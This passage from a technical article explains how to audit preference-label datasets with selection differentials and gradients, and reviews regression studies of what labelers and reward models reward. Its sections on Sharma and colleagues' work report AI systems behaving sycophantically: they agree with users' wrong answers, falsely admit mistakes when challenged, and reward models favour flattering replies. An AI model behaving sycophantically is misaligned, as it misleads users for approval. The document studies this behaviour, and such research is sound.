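S = mean(chosen) − ½[mean(chosen) + mean(rejected)] = ½[mean(chosen) − mean(rejected)]

So S is half the average chosen-minus-rejected difference. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray*, chosen responses are about 16 characters longer on average, so S for length is about 8 characters. If a labeler declares a tie, both responses get w = 1, so the pair adds nothing to the shift but still counts towards the averages.

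For P, call the responses A and B in any order and let dᵢ be A's score on trait i minus B's. Each entry of the matrix is half the average product of two differences:

Pᵢⱼ = ½ E[dᵢdⱼ]

The ½ is needed because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. P therefore estimates the variances and covariances of the traits among responses to the same prompt. The gradients are β = P⁻¹S as before, and the standard deviation for standardising βᵢ is √Pᵢᵢ.

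Regression software gives the same β if the auditor codes the label as +1 when A won and −1 when B won, and regresses it on the differences without a constant. The fitted equation is

w(A) = 1 + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

A response's relative fitness is twice its chance of winning. A standardised gradient of 0.40 therefore means that increasing the trait by one standard deviation, against the same rival, raises the chance of winning by about 20 percentage points.

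Many datasets store the chosen response first. If the auditor always takes that response as A, the label is always +1, so a regression that includes a constant fits perfectly with a constant of 1 and every gradient at zero. A constant is worth including when the dataset records which response the labeler saw first. If the auditor takes that response as A, the constant measures how much labelers favor the first position.

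Taking the difference within each pair removes variation between prompts, which would otherwise hide the effects of the traits. A request for a capital city gets a few words and a request for an essay gets a thousand, but labelers never compare those two answers. Suppose S for length is 20 words, and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words among responses to one prompt but 300 across the whole dataset. The gradient from differences is 20 / 100², or 0.002 per word. A regression on all responses pooled would give 20 / 300², about 0.0002, and make the labelers look one ninth as sensitive to length as they are. With several traits, pooling can also make the wrong trait look important, because traits may be correlated across prompts in ways they aren't within a prompt.

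Biologists know this problem from soft selection, in which an animal's fitness depends on how its trait compares with those of its local rivals. A preference pair is the most extreme case, since each response has one rival and exactly one of the two wins. Dobson, Pick and colleagues, in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, consider a population whose average trait value is higher in the second year than in the first. Under soft selection, a regression that pools both years underestimates the gradient, even when selection is equally strong in each. Centring the trait on the local average helps. *Comparing lifetime and annual fitness measures reveals differences in selection outcomes* (2025) does this by measuring animals' emergence dates from each year's mean.

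### Traits that never differ within a pair

If both responses in every pair have the same value of a trait, the trait's differences are all zero, and so are its row and column in P. P then has no inverse, and the trait's gradient can't be computed. The auditor has to drop the trait and should list it as untested, because its shift would be zero whether or not labelers care about it.

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the traits that vary within pairs, from its expressed preferences, the traits that predict the labels. They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model asked for four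 answers reflecting diverse values, and they differ more in content. Researchers auditing PRISM could therefore learn much about preferences on refusals but less about preferences between competing values, whatever its annotators believed.

An audit can also miss a trait that varies widely across the dataset, because the regression uses only differences within pairs. Both responses in a pair are usually in the language of the prompt, for example, so the difference in language is nearly always zero. Traits that rarely differ within a pair are almost as hard to audit. If only 20 of 1,000 pairs differ in whether a response refuses, the estimate for refusal depends on those 20. Auditors can count the pairs that differ in each trait before anyone labels them. If there are too few, they can generate responses that differ in that trait.

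### From Bradley-Terry coefficients to selection gradients

A straight line can predict a chance of winning above 100%, so most people who analyse preference pairs use logistic regression instead. It follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(r(A)) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

where p is the chance that A wins. This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Now suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its traits plus some amount c that depends only on the prompt:

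r = c + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

Both responses have the same c, so it cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ

Logistic regression of the label on the trait differences estimates the b's. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, because c cancels, comparisons can never reveal it. Labels from an easy prompt and an impossible one look the same, since each pair has one winner.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels only the effects that add equally to both responses' scores. If labelers prefer long answers to essay prompts and short answers to factual ones, the length coefficient averages these two preferences. To estimate them separately, the auditor can multiply the length difference by the prompt type and add the product as another trait.

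The b's aren't selection gradients yet, because they measure changes in log-odds and S is in units of relative fitness. Fredric Janzen and Hal Stern published a conversion for survival data in 1998. Morrissey and Goudie (2022), in *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log-linear models*, describe it as fitting the logistic model, averaging its slope over the observed individuals and rescaling to relative fitness. For a preference pair the steps are:

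1. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so a small increase in A's trait i, with B unchanged, raises A's chance of winning by bᵢp(1 − p) per unit.
2. Averaging over all the pairs gives bᵢ × mean[p(1 − p)].
3. Relative fitness is the chance of winning divided by its average. Half of all responses win, so dividing by ½ gives

βᵢ = 2bᵢ × mean[p(1 − p)]

When the model predicts a probability p of 0.5 for every pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the gradient is half the logistic coefficient. As the predictions move toward 0 or 1, p(1 − p) falls, and so does the multiplier, 2p(1 − p). If the coefficient for detail is 0.94 per standard deviation and p(1 − p) averages 0.213, the gradient is 2 × 0.94 × 0.213 = 0.40.

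For survival data, step 3 divides by the proportion that survived. Iowa State University's *Logistic Regression Analysis of Selection and Estimation of Selection Gradients* applies this to Bumpus's data on 87 male sparrows, 51 of which survived (a proportion of 0.586). The coefficient for body length is −2.43 per standard deviation and p(1 − p) averages 0.121, so the gradient is −2.43 × 0.121 / 0.586, or about −0.50, with a standard error of 0.13.

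The conversion multiplies every coefficient by the same positive number, so it can't change a sign or the order of the traits. It isn't needed to rank traits, but it is needed to compare β with S. It also provides a check, because the average slope and the straight-line fit agree when traits follow a normal distribution. If the converted gradients differ a lot from those of the linear regression, it is usually because some trait differences have long tails, and the auditor should look at the most extreme pairs.

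### Reading S against β

The useful output is a table that shows S and β side by side for every trait on the list. The table below uses invented values, in standard deviations. Detail has a correlation of 0.6 with both length and jargon and 0.5 with headings, and the other correlations are 0.2 or 0.3.

| Trait | S | β | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.22 | 0.40 | Large S, large β: a target |
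| Headings | 0.11 | 0.00 | Large S, β near zero: a hitchhiker |
| Length | 0.02 | −0.20 | Small S, large β: a masked target |
| Jargon | 0.10 | −0.10 | Opposite signs: the trait rises although labelers mark it down |

Detail is the straightforward case. Chosen responses have more of it, and they still do when the other traits are equal.

The number of headings rises only because detailed answers tend to have more of them. Before calling a trait a hitchhiker, however, the auditor should check the standard error as well as the estimate. A gradient of 0.00 ± 0.02 rules out all but a slight effect, while 0.00 ± 0.15 is compatible with a preference as strong as any found in most audits. It helps to decide in advance how small a gradient must be to ignore. For instance, a gradient of 0.05 raises the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points.

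Length shows the hidden penalty for wordiness described earlier, which a comparison of averages would miss.

The two-trait formula in *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) implies that S and β have opposite signs when indirect selection opposes direct selection and is stronger. In the table, direct selection changes jargon by −0.10 and selection on length by another −0.04, but selection on detail changes it by +0.24. The chosen responses therefore contain more jargon, and a developer could wrongly conclude that labelers like jargon when they dislike it.

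Opposite signs for a trait's shift and its regression coefficient are worth interpreting only when both numbers are clearly different from zero. Holsinger notes opposite signs for the thorax in Lande and Arnold's bugs, but the shift was not statistically significant, so it is safer to read the thorax as a masked target.

### How many pairs?

N pairs contain 2N responses, so the standard error of a standardised gradient is roughly √(VIF / 2N), or a little less if the traits predict the labels well. With 200 pairs, the jargon gradient of −0.10 would have a standard error of 0.06 and could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.03. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gradient of 0.05 at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,600 pairs if the trait is uncorrelated with the others, and about 16,000 if its VIF is 10.

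Biologists have often worked with far less data. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, reviewed 298 published selection differentials and found that most of the studies were too small to reliably detect the selection they reported. They recommend samples of at least several hundred individuals. They also found that publishing only significant results could explain why smaller studies report stronger selection. An audit that reports only its significant traits would have the same bias, so the table should include every trait on the original list.

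These numbers are reliable only if each pair is new evidence, and often it isn't. If a labeler ranks four responses to one prompt, the dataset gains six pairs but only four texts. Similarly, a thousand pairs labeled by five people each provide less evidence than 5,000 separate pairs. The simplest solution is the bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly redraws the dataset at random with replacement, reruns the regression each time, and takes the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Morrissey and Goudie found in simulations that this worked better than the textbook formula for the ordinary regression. With preference data, the auditor should redraw prompts with all their pairs. If a few people supplied most of the labels, redrawing labelers with all their labels gives a more realistic standard error.

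A field study that measures the same animals repeatedly can give each animal its own baseline fitness. A baseline for each labeler would have no effect on preference pairs, because harsh and generous labelers alike pick one winner from each pair. Labelers also differ in taste, so each may need separate gradients. On one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that giving labelers their own coefficients improved predictions of their other choices.

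Repetition also allows a test of whether a trait itself affects fitness. Dobson and colleagues reason that if it does, a unit of the trait should have the same effect whether it comes from a difference between individuals or a change within one, so they estimate a separate gradient for each. An auditor could do the same by treating the models that wrote the responses as the individuals. Some of the difference in length within a pair arises because one model usually writes more, and the rest because a particular answer happened to run long. If labelers respond to length itself, a hundred extra words should have the same effect in both cases. A much steeper gradient for differences between models would suggest that the wordier models are better in some way nobody scored. Noise in the trait scores can also produce this gap by flattening the gradient for differences within a model, so the test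 works best for traits like length that a program can count exactly.

### Held-out accuracy as a check for missing traits

Moorad notes that S for one trait doesn't depend on which other traits are in the analysis, but β does. In the invented example, an auditor who forgot to score detail would get the same S for the other three traits, but the gradients would become 0.09 for headings, 0.08 for jargon and −0.02 for length. Headings would look like a target, jargon would look rewarded instead of penalized, and the penalty for length would nearly vanish.

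The table alone would not reveal this, but the regression's predictions might. The regression would pick the winner in about 65% of new pairs with all four traits, and in about 57% without detail. Moorad suggests trusting gradients more as the traits explain more of the variation in fitness. In preference data they can never explain all of it, because labelers disagree with each other and with themselves. It is better to compare the regression's accuracy with that of a reward model trained on the same pairs, which takes the full text as input and can use traits nobody listed. The auditor should test both on prompts that were not used to train either one.

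By this standard, Sharma and colleagues did well. Their 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, against about 72% for a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Movva and colleagues' features left a wider gap. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across seven datasets, their features averaged 0.672 and a reward model 0.766, so the features captured roughly two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Correctness would have been a large missing trait on those questions.

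A wide gap is good evidence that the regression is missing a trait, but a narrow gap is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because a measured trait can predict almost as well as an unmeasured one it correlates with. If detail and headings had a correlation of 0.95, leaving out detail would barely reduce accuracy, and the regression would attribute nearly all of detail's effect to headings.

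## What regressions on preference datasets have found

Several teams have regressed preference labels on the traits of responses. None reports S and β side by side, and each holds different traits fixed, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

### Agreement with the user in Anthropic's data

Sharma and colleagues ran their regression as part of a larger study of sycophancy, which first tested five 2023 AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument or poem warmer feedback when the user claimed to like it. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Although the assistants could name the poet of a famous poem when asked, they often went along with users who credited it to someone else.

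Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether such feedback rewards agreement. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, using the 23 features described earlier, to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. The regression's prior assumed that every effect was close to zero, so estimates moved away from zero only as far as the data supported.

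No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal. A favored trait therefore lets a response beat an otherwise equal rival at most about 56% of the time, a relative fitness of 1.12. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of winning, and truthfulness also helped. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data removed, and again with individual features left out. Matching the user remained among the strongest predictors each time, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked above it.

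This is decent evidence of direct selection for agreement, but the trait is broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. A vegetarian recipe for a user who mentions being vegetarian would score well without being flattery. The feature list also left out word count, so the estimated effects of "concise", "informative" and "rigorous" would include part of any preference for length.

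### Rewarded agreement can still fall

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on labelers' choices picks sycophantic answers, as it might if labelers reward agreement. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same data. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best of n for values of n up to 32. As n rose, the picks became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But they were consistently more sycophantic than the same reward model's picks when each conversation opened with a request for truthful answers.

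Sharma and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can fall because it is only one of several traits the reward model favors. To illustrate with S = Pβ, suppose agreement has a gradient of 0.1 and truthfulness 0.2. When the user is wrong, agreeing usually means saying something false, so the two traits might have a correlation of −0.7. The shift in agreement is then 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.04, so agreement becomes rarer even though the chooser rewards it. When the user asks for feedback on a poem, there may be no fact to get wrong, so the same gradients would make agreement more common.

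That can't be the whole explanation, because repeated misattributions fell under best-of-n but rose, along with sycophantic feedback, during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The reinforcement learning used a different model and mix of prompts, and either could have changed the result.

Another test compared replies that corrected a user's mistake with replies that agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained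 corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure needs careful interpretation because the reward model may have been responding to explanation and polish as much as to agreement. Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 samples, while people wrote the bare corrections without supporting detail. The crowdworkers' choices also need careful interpretation, since they were not the users who held the misconceptions and had no internet access to check the facts. If they chose the agreeing reply, it had probably convinced them.

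Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and used the reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, it selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, when no truthful reply was available. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

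### Seven datasets with only length held fixed

Movva and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder, which finds traits without a predefined list, to seven datasets. Three were mentioned earlier, namely PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used. LMArena contains votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots. The Reddit data pairs heavily upvoted comments with less popular ones. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and a mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models.

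They ran a separate logistic regression for each trait, controlling only for the difference in word count. They report how much more often a response wins when it has more of the trait than its rival, compared with when it has less. This contrast is wider than the one Sharma and colleagues used, so their 6 points would be about 12 on this scale.

Raters across the datasets tended to prefer direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points in LMArena, and writing in prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points in Community Alignment. Still, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs.

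Most other preferences depended on the dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone made a response more likely to be chosen in LMArena but much less likely in PRISM. Developers often mix such datasets for training, and someone auditing the mixture could find a weak average preference that describes none of the groups in it.

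### What controlling for length leaves in

These estimates control only for length, so they fall between selection differentials and selection gradients. They exclude the part of a trait's shift that comes from selection on length, but still include any part that comes from selection on other correlated traits.

The invented example from the previous section shows how little controlling for length can accomplish. Headings had a shift of 0.11 and a true gradient of zero, but a regression on headings and length, without detail, still gives 0.11. Detail had a shift of 0.22 and a full gradient of 0.40, and controlling for length gives an estimate of about 0.33. Jargon comes out at +0.10, although the labelers in the example mark it down by 0.10.

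Movva and colleagues describe the length control as optional and report that "length-like" features emerge as preferences without it. They don't report how much the control changes each estimate. Some length-like traits remain even with the control. In the Tulu data, a short, minimal response lowered the win rate by 34 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a brief reply without explanation lowered it by 28. Such replies may lose because they lack content, or the control may miss part of the effect of length, because it treats an increase from 10 to 60 words the same as an increase from 400 to 450.

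In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, even though about 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left. Labelers were probably penalizing irrelevance rather than sustainability itself. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for ecological reasons. If the regression included relevance, the penalty might shrink or disappear. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even on prompts where the subject matters.

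Movva and colleagues did sometimes hold more traits fixed. LMArena voters marked responses down by 14 points for avoiding sexual content, which could have been a side effect of disliking refusals. The preference persisted when the researchers controlled for refusal, and also when they dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal. For five of the datasets, they also put each dataset's ten strongest traits into one regression. Of the 50 traits, 43 had statistically significant effects, and 34 still did after they added ten traits per dataset from a rival method, Inverse Constitutional AI. Most of the traits therefore predict something that the others don't, but about a fifth of the 43 lost significance when the regression included more traits.

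The trait names are also approximate. A language model wrote each description after reading five pairs. The correlation between descriptions and patterns averaged 0.33 across all 32 patterns per dataset, including the ones Movva and colleagues discarded. An effect listed under "refuses user's request" is the effect of the numerical pattern, which may cover somewhat more or less than the phrase suggests.

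### Refusals and 1,000 flipped labels

Refusing had the largest negative effect of any trait in LMArena, at −31 points. A refusal would beat an answer of equal length only about 34% of the time. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest scores on this trait and found that the refusals were mostly correct. Users asked for toxic or sexual material, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that supplied it. The voters seem to be selecting against refusal here, but most developers would not want a model to learn from those votes.

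Movva and colleagues then flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal became the chosen response, and trained a small reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

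This is stronger evidence than a regression coefficient because it comes from changing the labels and observing the effect on the reward model. It shows that a small, identifiable group of votes was responsible for much of the unsafe scoring. It doesn't explain why the voters chose as they did, and at 46.2%, the reward model still gets most of the safety questions wrong.

The same 1,000 votes also affect language model rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena-style ratings with the flipped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

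### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

The people who run that website, formerly Chatbot Arena and now Arena, had already tried to separate the quality of a model from the style of its answers. Their ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry regression in which each model has one coefficient for its strength. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four traits of the answers: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds that the left-hand model wins become

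(strength of left model − strength of right model) + b₁Z₁ + b₂Z₂ + b₃Z₃ + b₄Z₄

where the Z's are the differences in style. For length, Z is the difference in tokens divided by the total in both answers. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) and for little between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02).

Length was the style trait that mattered most, far more than the Markdown traits. With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

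Including a strength coefficient for each model makes this a better test of length, because these coefficients account for every trait that stays constant within a model, including traits nobody has measured. If wordy models win because they reason better, for example, their strength coefficients absorb that advantage. The length coefficient then depends mainly on whether a given model does better in the comparisons where its answer is long relative to its rival's.

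The regression can't account for traits that vary from answer to answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation in response to a reasoning question, which makes the answer both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational, and they planned randomized trials to address the problem. For the same reason, the style-controlled ranking isn't necessarily fairer than the original. If useful detail takes extra words, controlling for length removes some of the credit a model deserves for supplying that detail.

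The two analyses of this website's votes differ on Markdown. Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage at equal length, while Li and colleagues found that Markdown was secondary. One likely reason is that only Li and colleagues controlled for the model. Models that format heavily may also be better in other ways, and a regression without model coefficients would attribute some of the effect of those other qualities to formatting. The two teams also used different sets of votes and different units, so it's unclear how much of the gap the model control explains.

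Other rankings use similar controls. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite as a precedent, uses a regression to estimate what an AI judge would prefer if both outputs were equally long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Arena has released its ranking code as Arena-Rank. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena also publishes a fraction of its data, so outsiders can refit the regression with traits they choose, such as refusal.

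### Is the preference for length real?

The fullest regression on length uses PRISM, where participants rated up to four responses to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues included 12 text features together and controlled for prompt, model and screen position. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31). Relevance to the prompt was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.93, and refusal language with a decrease of 2.14. Length mattered more than formatting once the model was held fixed, as it did on the Arena leaderboard.

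In later turns of the conversations, participants rated two samples from the same model. Length still raised the ratings, but by only 1.84 points, down from 5.56. Comparing samples from the same model rules out any constant difference between models, so the preference for longer answers isn't just a preference for the models that write them. The drop is harder to interpret, since samples from one model may resemble each other and participants rated them later in the conversation.

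These results support direct selection on length, or on something closely correlated with it across answers. The obvious candidate is the amount of useful information, which no audit has measured well. Chen and colleagues used the density of numbers and capitalized words to approximate informativeness. This density had almost no relation to how factual and informative participants found a response (a standardized coefficient of 0.01), while length had a clearer one (0.09). Some of the effect attributed to length is therefore probably due to information. Participants also gave length more weight when prompts were longer or the topic was controversial, as we would expect if they valued the content of the extra words.

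Preferred answers aren't longer in every dataset. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses, whether people or AI models did the ranking. The selection differential for length was therefore about zero, but length could still be a masked target.

### Confidence covers several traits

Movva and colleagues found traits related to expressed confidence in several datasets. The changes below are in percentage points, with word count held fixed.

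| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
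| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

PRISM participants marked down both uncertainty and definitive opinions. A simple preference for confident-sounding responses would fit the HH-RLHF and Reddit results, but not this one. PRISM steered many conversations toward contested subjects such as abortion and religion, where people apparently wanted a response that engaged with the question without taking a firm side.

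Several of these traits also combine a tone with a failure to answer. "I'm not sure what you mean" and "It's probably the battery, though it could be the alternator" both express uncertainty, but only the second helps someone whose car won't start. The PRISM ratings offer some evidence that the failure to answer matters more. Chen and colleagues counted cautious phrases and caveats and found that, with length and refusal language held fixed, these were associated with ratings 0.05 points higher, with a standard error of 0.16, so hedging words alone seem to have had almost no effect.

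HH-RLHF provides the best evidence that labelers reward tone itself. Sharma and colleagues found that authoritativeness predicted preferences about as well as agreement did, even with informativeness, relevance and truthfulness held fixed. But GPT-4 scored those three traits imperfectly, so some of the apparent reward for authoritativeness may be a reward for substance. Movva and colleagues point out that a model trained on HH-RLHF may simply learn to avoid expressing uncertainty, whichever trait labelers meant to reward.

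### Sycophancy rests on less evidence

Only Sharma and colleagues scored agreement with the user directly. Movva and colleagues' method probably misses it, because their embeddings represent the responses without the prompt. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic if the user's statement was false, but the response alone doesn't show whether it was. Adding information about how the prompt and response interact barely improved their predictions on average, but in HH-RLHF it raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Agreement with the user could account for part of that gain, but so could correctness, which also depends on the prompt.

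Of the traits tested across datasets, the closest to disagreement with the user was a critical stance that emphasizes harms and negative consequences, which the study describes as anti-sycophantic. Reddit users preferred it, but Community Alignment annotators disliked it. The trait is a poor measure of disagreement because a response can criticize a policy that the user also opposes.

The regression evidence that people reward sycophancy comes mostly from one dataset and one trait, which is defined so broadly that it can include respecting a user's diet. The effect is at most about 6 points. Restricting the analysis to pairs where the user has stated something false would give a cleaner estimate, because agreeing would then mean endorsing an error.

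## Where the regression goes wrong

S = Pβ is an algebraic identity, so it holds whichever traits an auditor lists and however inaccurate the scores are. Reading β as a record of what labelers respond to is riskier. Biologists have found many ways a selection gradient can be misleading, and nearly all of them have a counterpart in preference data.

### Traits nobody scored

In *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, Arnold (1983) reviews objections to the new method and concedes one of them, that selection may really act on traits nobody measured, calling this "a major limitation of the methodology". Measuring more traits reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

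The earlier example shows how large the error can be. The chooser there rewarded substance with a gradient of 0.30 and confidence with 0.10, and ignored length. Suppose the auditor never scores substance. Length and confidence still shift by 0.21 and 0.16, and their correlation is still 0.3, so the two-trait formula gives

length: (0.21 − 0.3 × 0.16) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.18

confidence: (0.16 − 0.3 × 0.21) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.11

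Length now appears to matter more than confidence, although the chooser ignores it. Collecting more pairs would only make the wrong answer more precise.

The false part of each gradient is the missing trait's own gradient multiplied by a slope, which measures how much the missing trait rises with the measured one when the other measured traits are held fixed. Substance, the missing trait, has a gradient of 0.30 and rises by 0.59 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length, so the false part of length's gradient is 0.59 × 0.30 = 0.18. Confident answers tend to have more substance, but hardly more than less confident answers of the same length, so the slope for confidence is only 0.02 and its gradient barely changes.

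Leaving out a trait is harmless only if it is uncorrelated with every trait in the regression or has no effect on the choice. Arnold's further claim that an unmeasured trait can't affect the gradient of a trait it is uncorrelated with isn't quite true when the regression includes several traits. If substance and confidence were uncorrelated in the example, leaving out substance would still cut the gradient for confidence from 0.10 to 0.04. The gradient for length would pick up some of the effect of substance. Because confident answers tend to be long, this would overestimate their chance of being chosen, and a lower gradient for confidence would offset the error.

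An auditor can't score a trait nobody has thought of, but can calculate how strong selection on it would have to be to produce a false length gradient of 0.18. If the trait rises by 0.6 standard deviations with each standard deviation of length, its own gradient would have to be 0.30, which is plausible. If it rises by only 0.2, its gradient would have to be 0.90, which is stronger than the storm's selection on the bugs' wings.

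### Noisy scores

Scoring substance solves the problem only if the scores are reliable. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. Suppose the substance score has a reliability of 0.5, so half its variance is random noise. If true substance has a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 2. The noise is unrelated to everything else, so the score's shift and its covariances with length and confidence stay the same. Replacing the 1 for substance in P with a 2 and solving again gives the third row of this table. The gradients are per standard deviation of each score.

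| Substance score | Substance | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Reliability 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Not scored | – | 0.18 | 0.11 |

If the substance score has a reliability of 0.5, controlling for it removes only about two-fifths of length's false gradient. Among answers with the same noisy score, the longer ones still tend to have more real substance, so length still helps to predict the winner. When an auditor reports that labelers prefer longer answers "even controlling for quality", the apparent preference may be due entirely to error in the quality score.

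*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the relationship. Westfall and Yarkoni then ran 10,000 simulations of 120 days each, in which the analyst has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4. Controlling for those ratings still left a false relationship between ice cream sales and deaths in 92% of the simulations.

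Larger samples make such errors more likely because they make small false effects detectable. With the noisy substance score, length's false gradient of 0.11 is about 1.4 standard errors from zero in an audit of 100 pairs, and an analyst would usually dismiss it as noise. In an audit of 1,000 pairs, it is more than four standard errors from zero. Preference datasets often have many thousands of pairs, so false gradients are likely to be highly statistically significant.

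Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, which would suggest that a mediocre score can be worse than a terrible one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traced this to an assumption that the trait of interest and the control are equally unreliable. When only the control is noisy, improving it always reduces the false association. A program can count length exactly, so only the substance score is noisy, and a mediocre one is better than none. The table follows the same pattern.

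Taking differences within pairs lowers reliability. Suppose true substance has a variance of 4 across the dataset but 1 among answers to the same prompt, and noise adds 1 in both cases. Reliability is then 0.8 across the dataset but only 0.5 within a prompt. A scorer that performs well on a varied benchmark may therefore be much less reliable in the comparisons the regression uses.

One remedy is to average several scores. The average of four scores, each with a reliability of 0.5, has a reliability of 0.8 if their errors are independent. Running the same language model four times doesn't guarantee independent errors, because it may repeat the same mistake. Another remedy is to estimate the noise variance and subtract it from the score's entry in P. In the example, changing the 2 back to a 1 recovers the true gradients. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build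 measurement error into the analysis. If nobody knows the reliability, the auditor can try several values and report which ones change the conclusion. With the noisy data above, length's gradient is 0.11 if the substance score is treated as exact, 0.07 if its reliability is 0.7, and zero if its reliability is 0.5.

### Scorers swayed by overall quality

The errors in a language model's trait scores may not be random. A model asked to rate only how confident an answer sounds may give a higher score to an answer it would also rate as good. Psychologists call this the halo effect when people do it.

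Suppose the confidence score equals true confidence plus half of substance. If the auditor has also scored substance exactly, the regression can separate the two, and confidence gets a gradient of 0.12 per standard deviation of its score. With a substance score of reliability 0.5, the gradient rises to 0.18. Without any substance score it is 0.21, about twice the 0.11 that an uncontaminated confidence score would have given. Contamination therefore distorts the estimate most when the auditor has measured quality badly, which is also when the regression gives length a false gradient.

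This doubt applies to the finding that labelers reward authoritativeness in HH-RLHF, because GPT-4 scored both authoritativeness and the qualities the regression held fixed. The risk is greater in datasets where an AI model chose the winners. If the same model also scores the traits, its overall preference for an answer affects both the choice of winner and the trait scores, so nearly any flattering trait can look as if it was selected directly.

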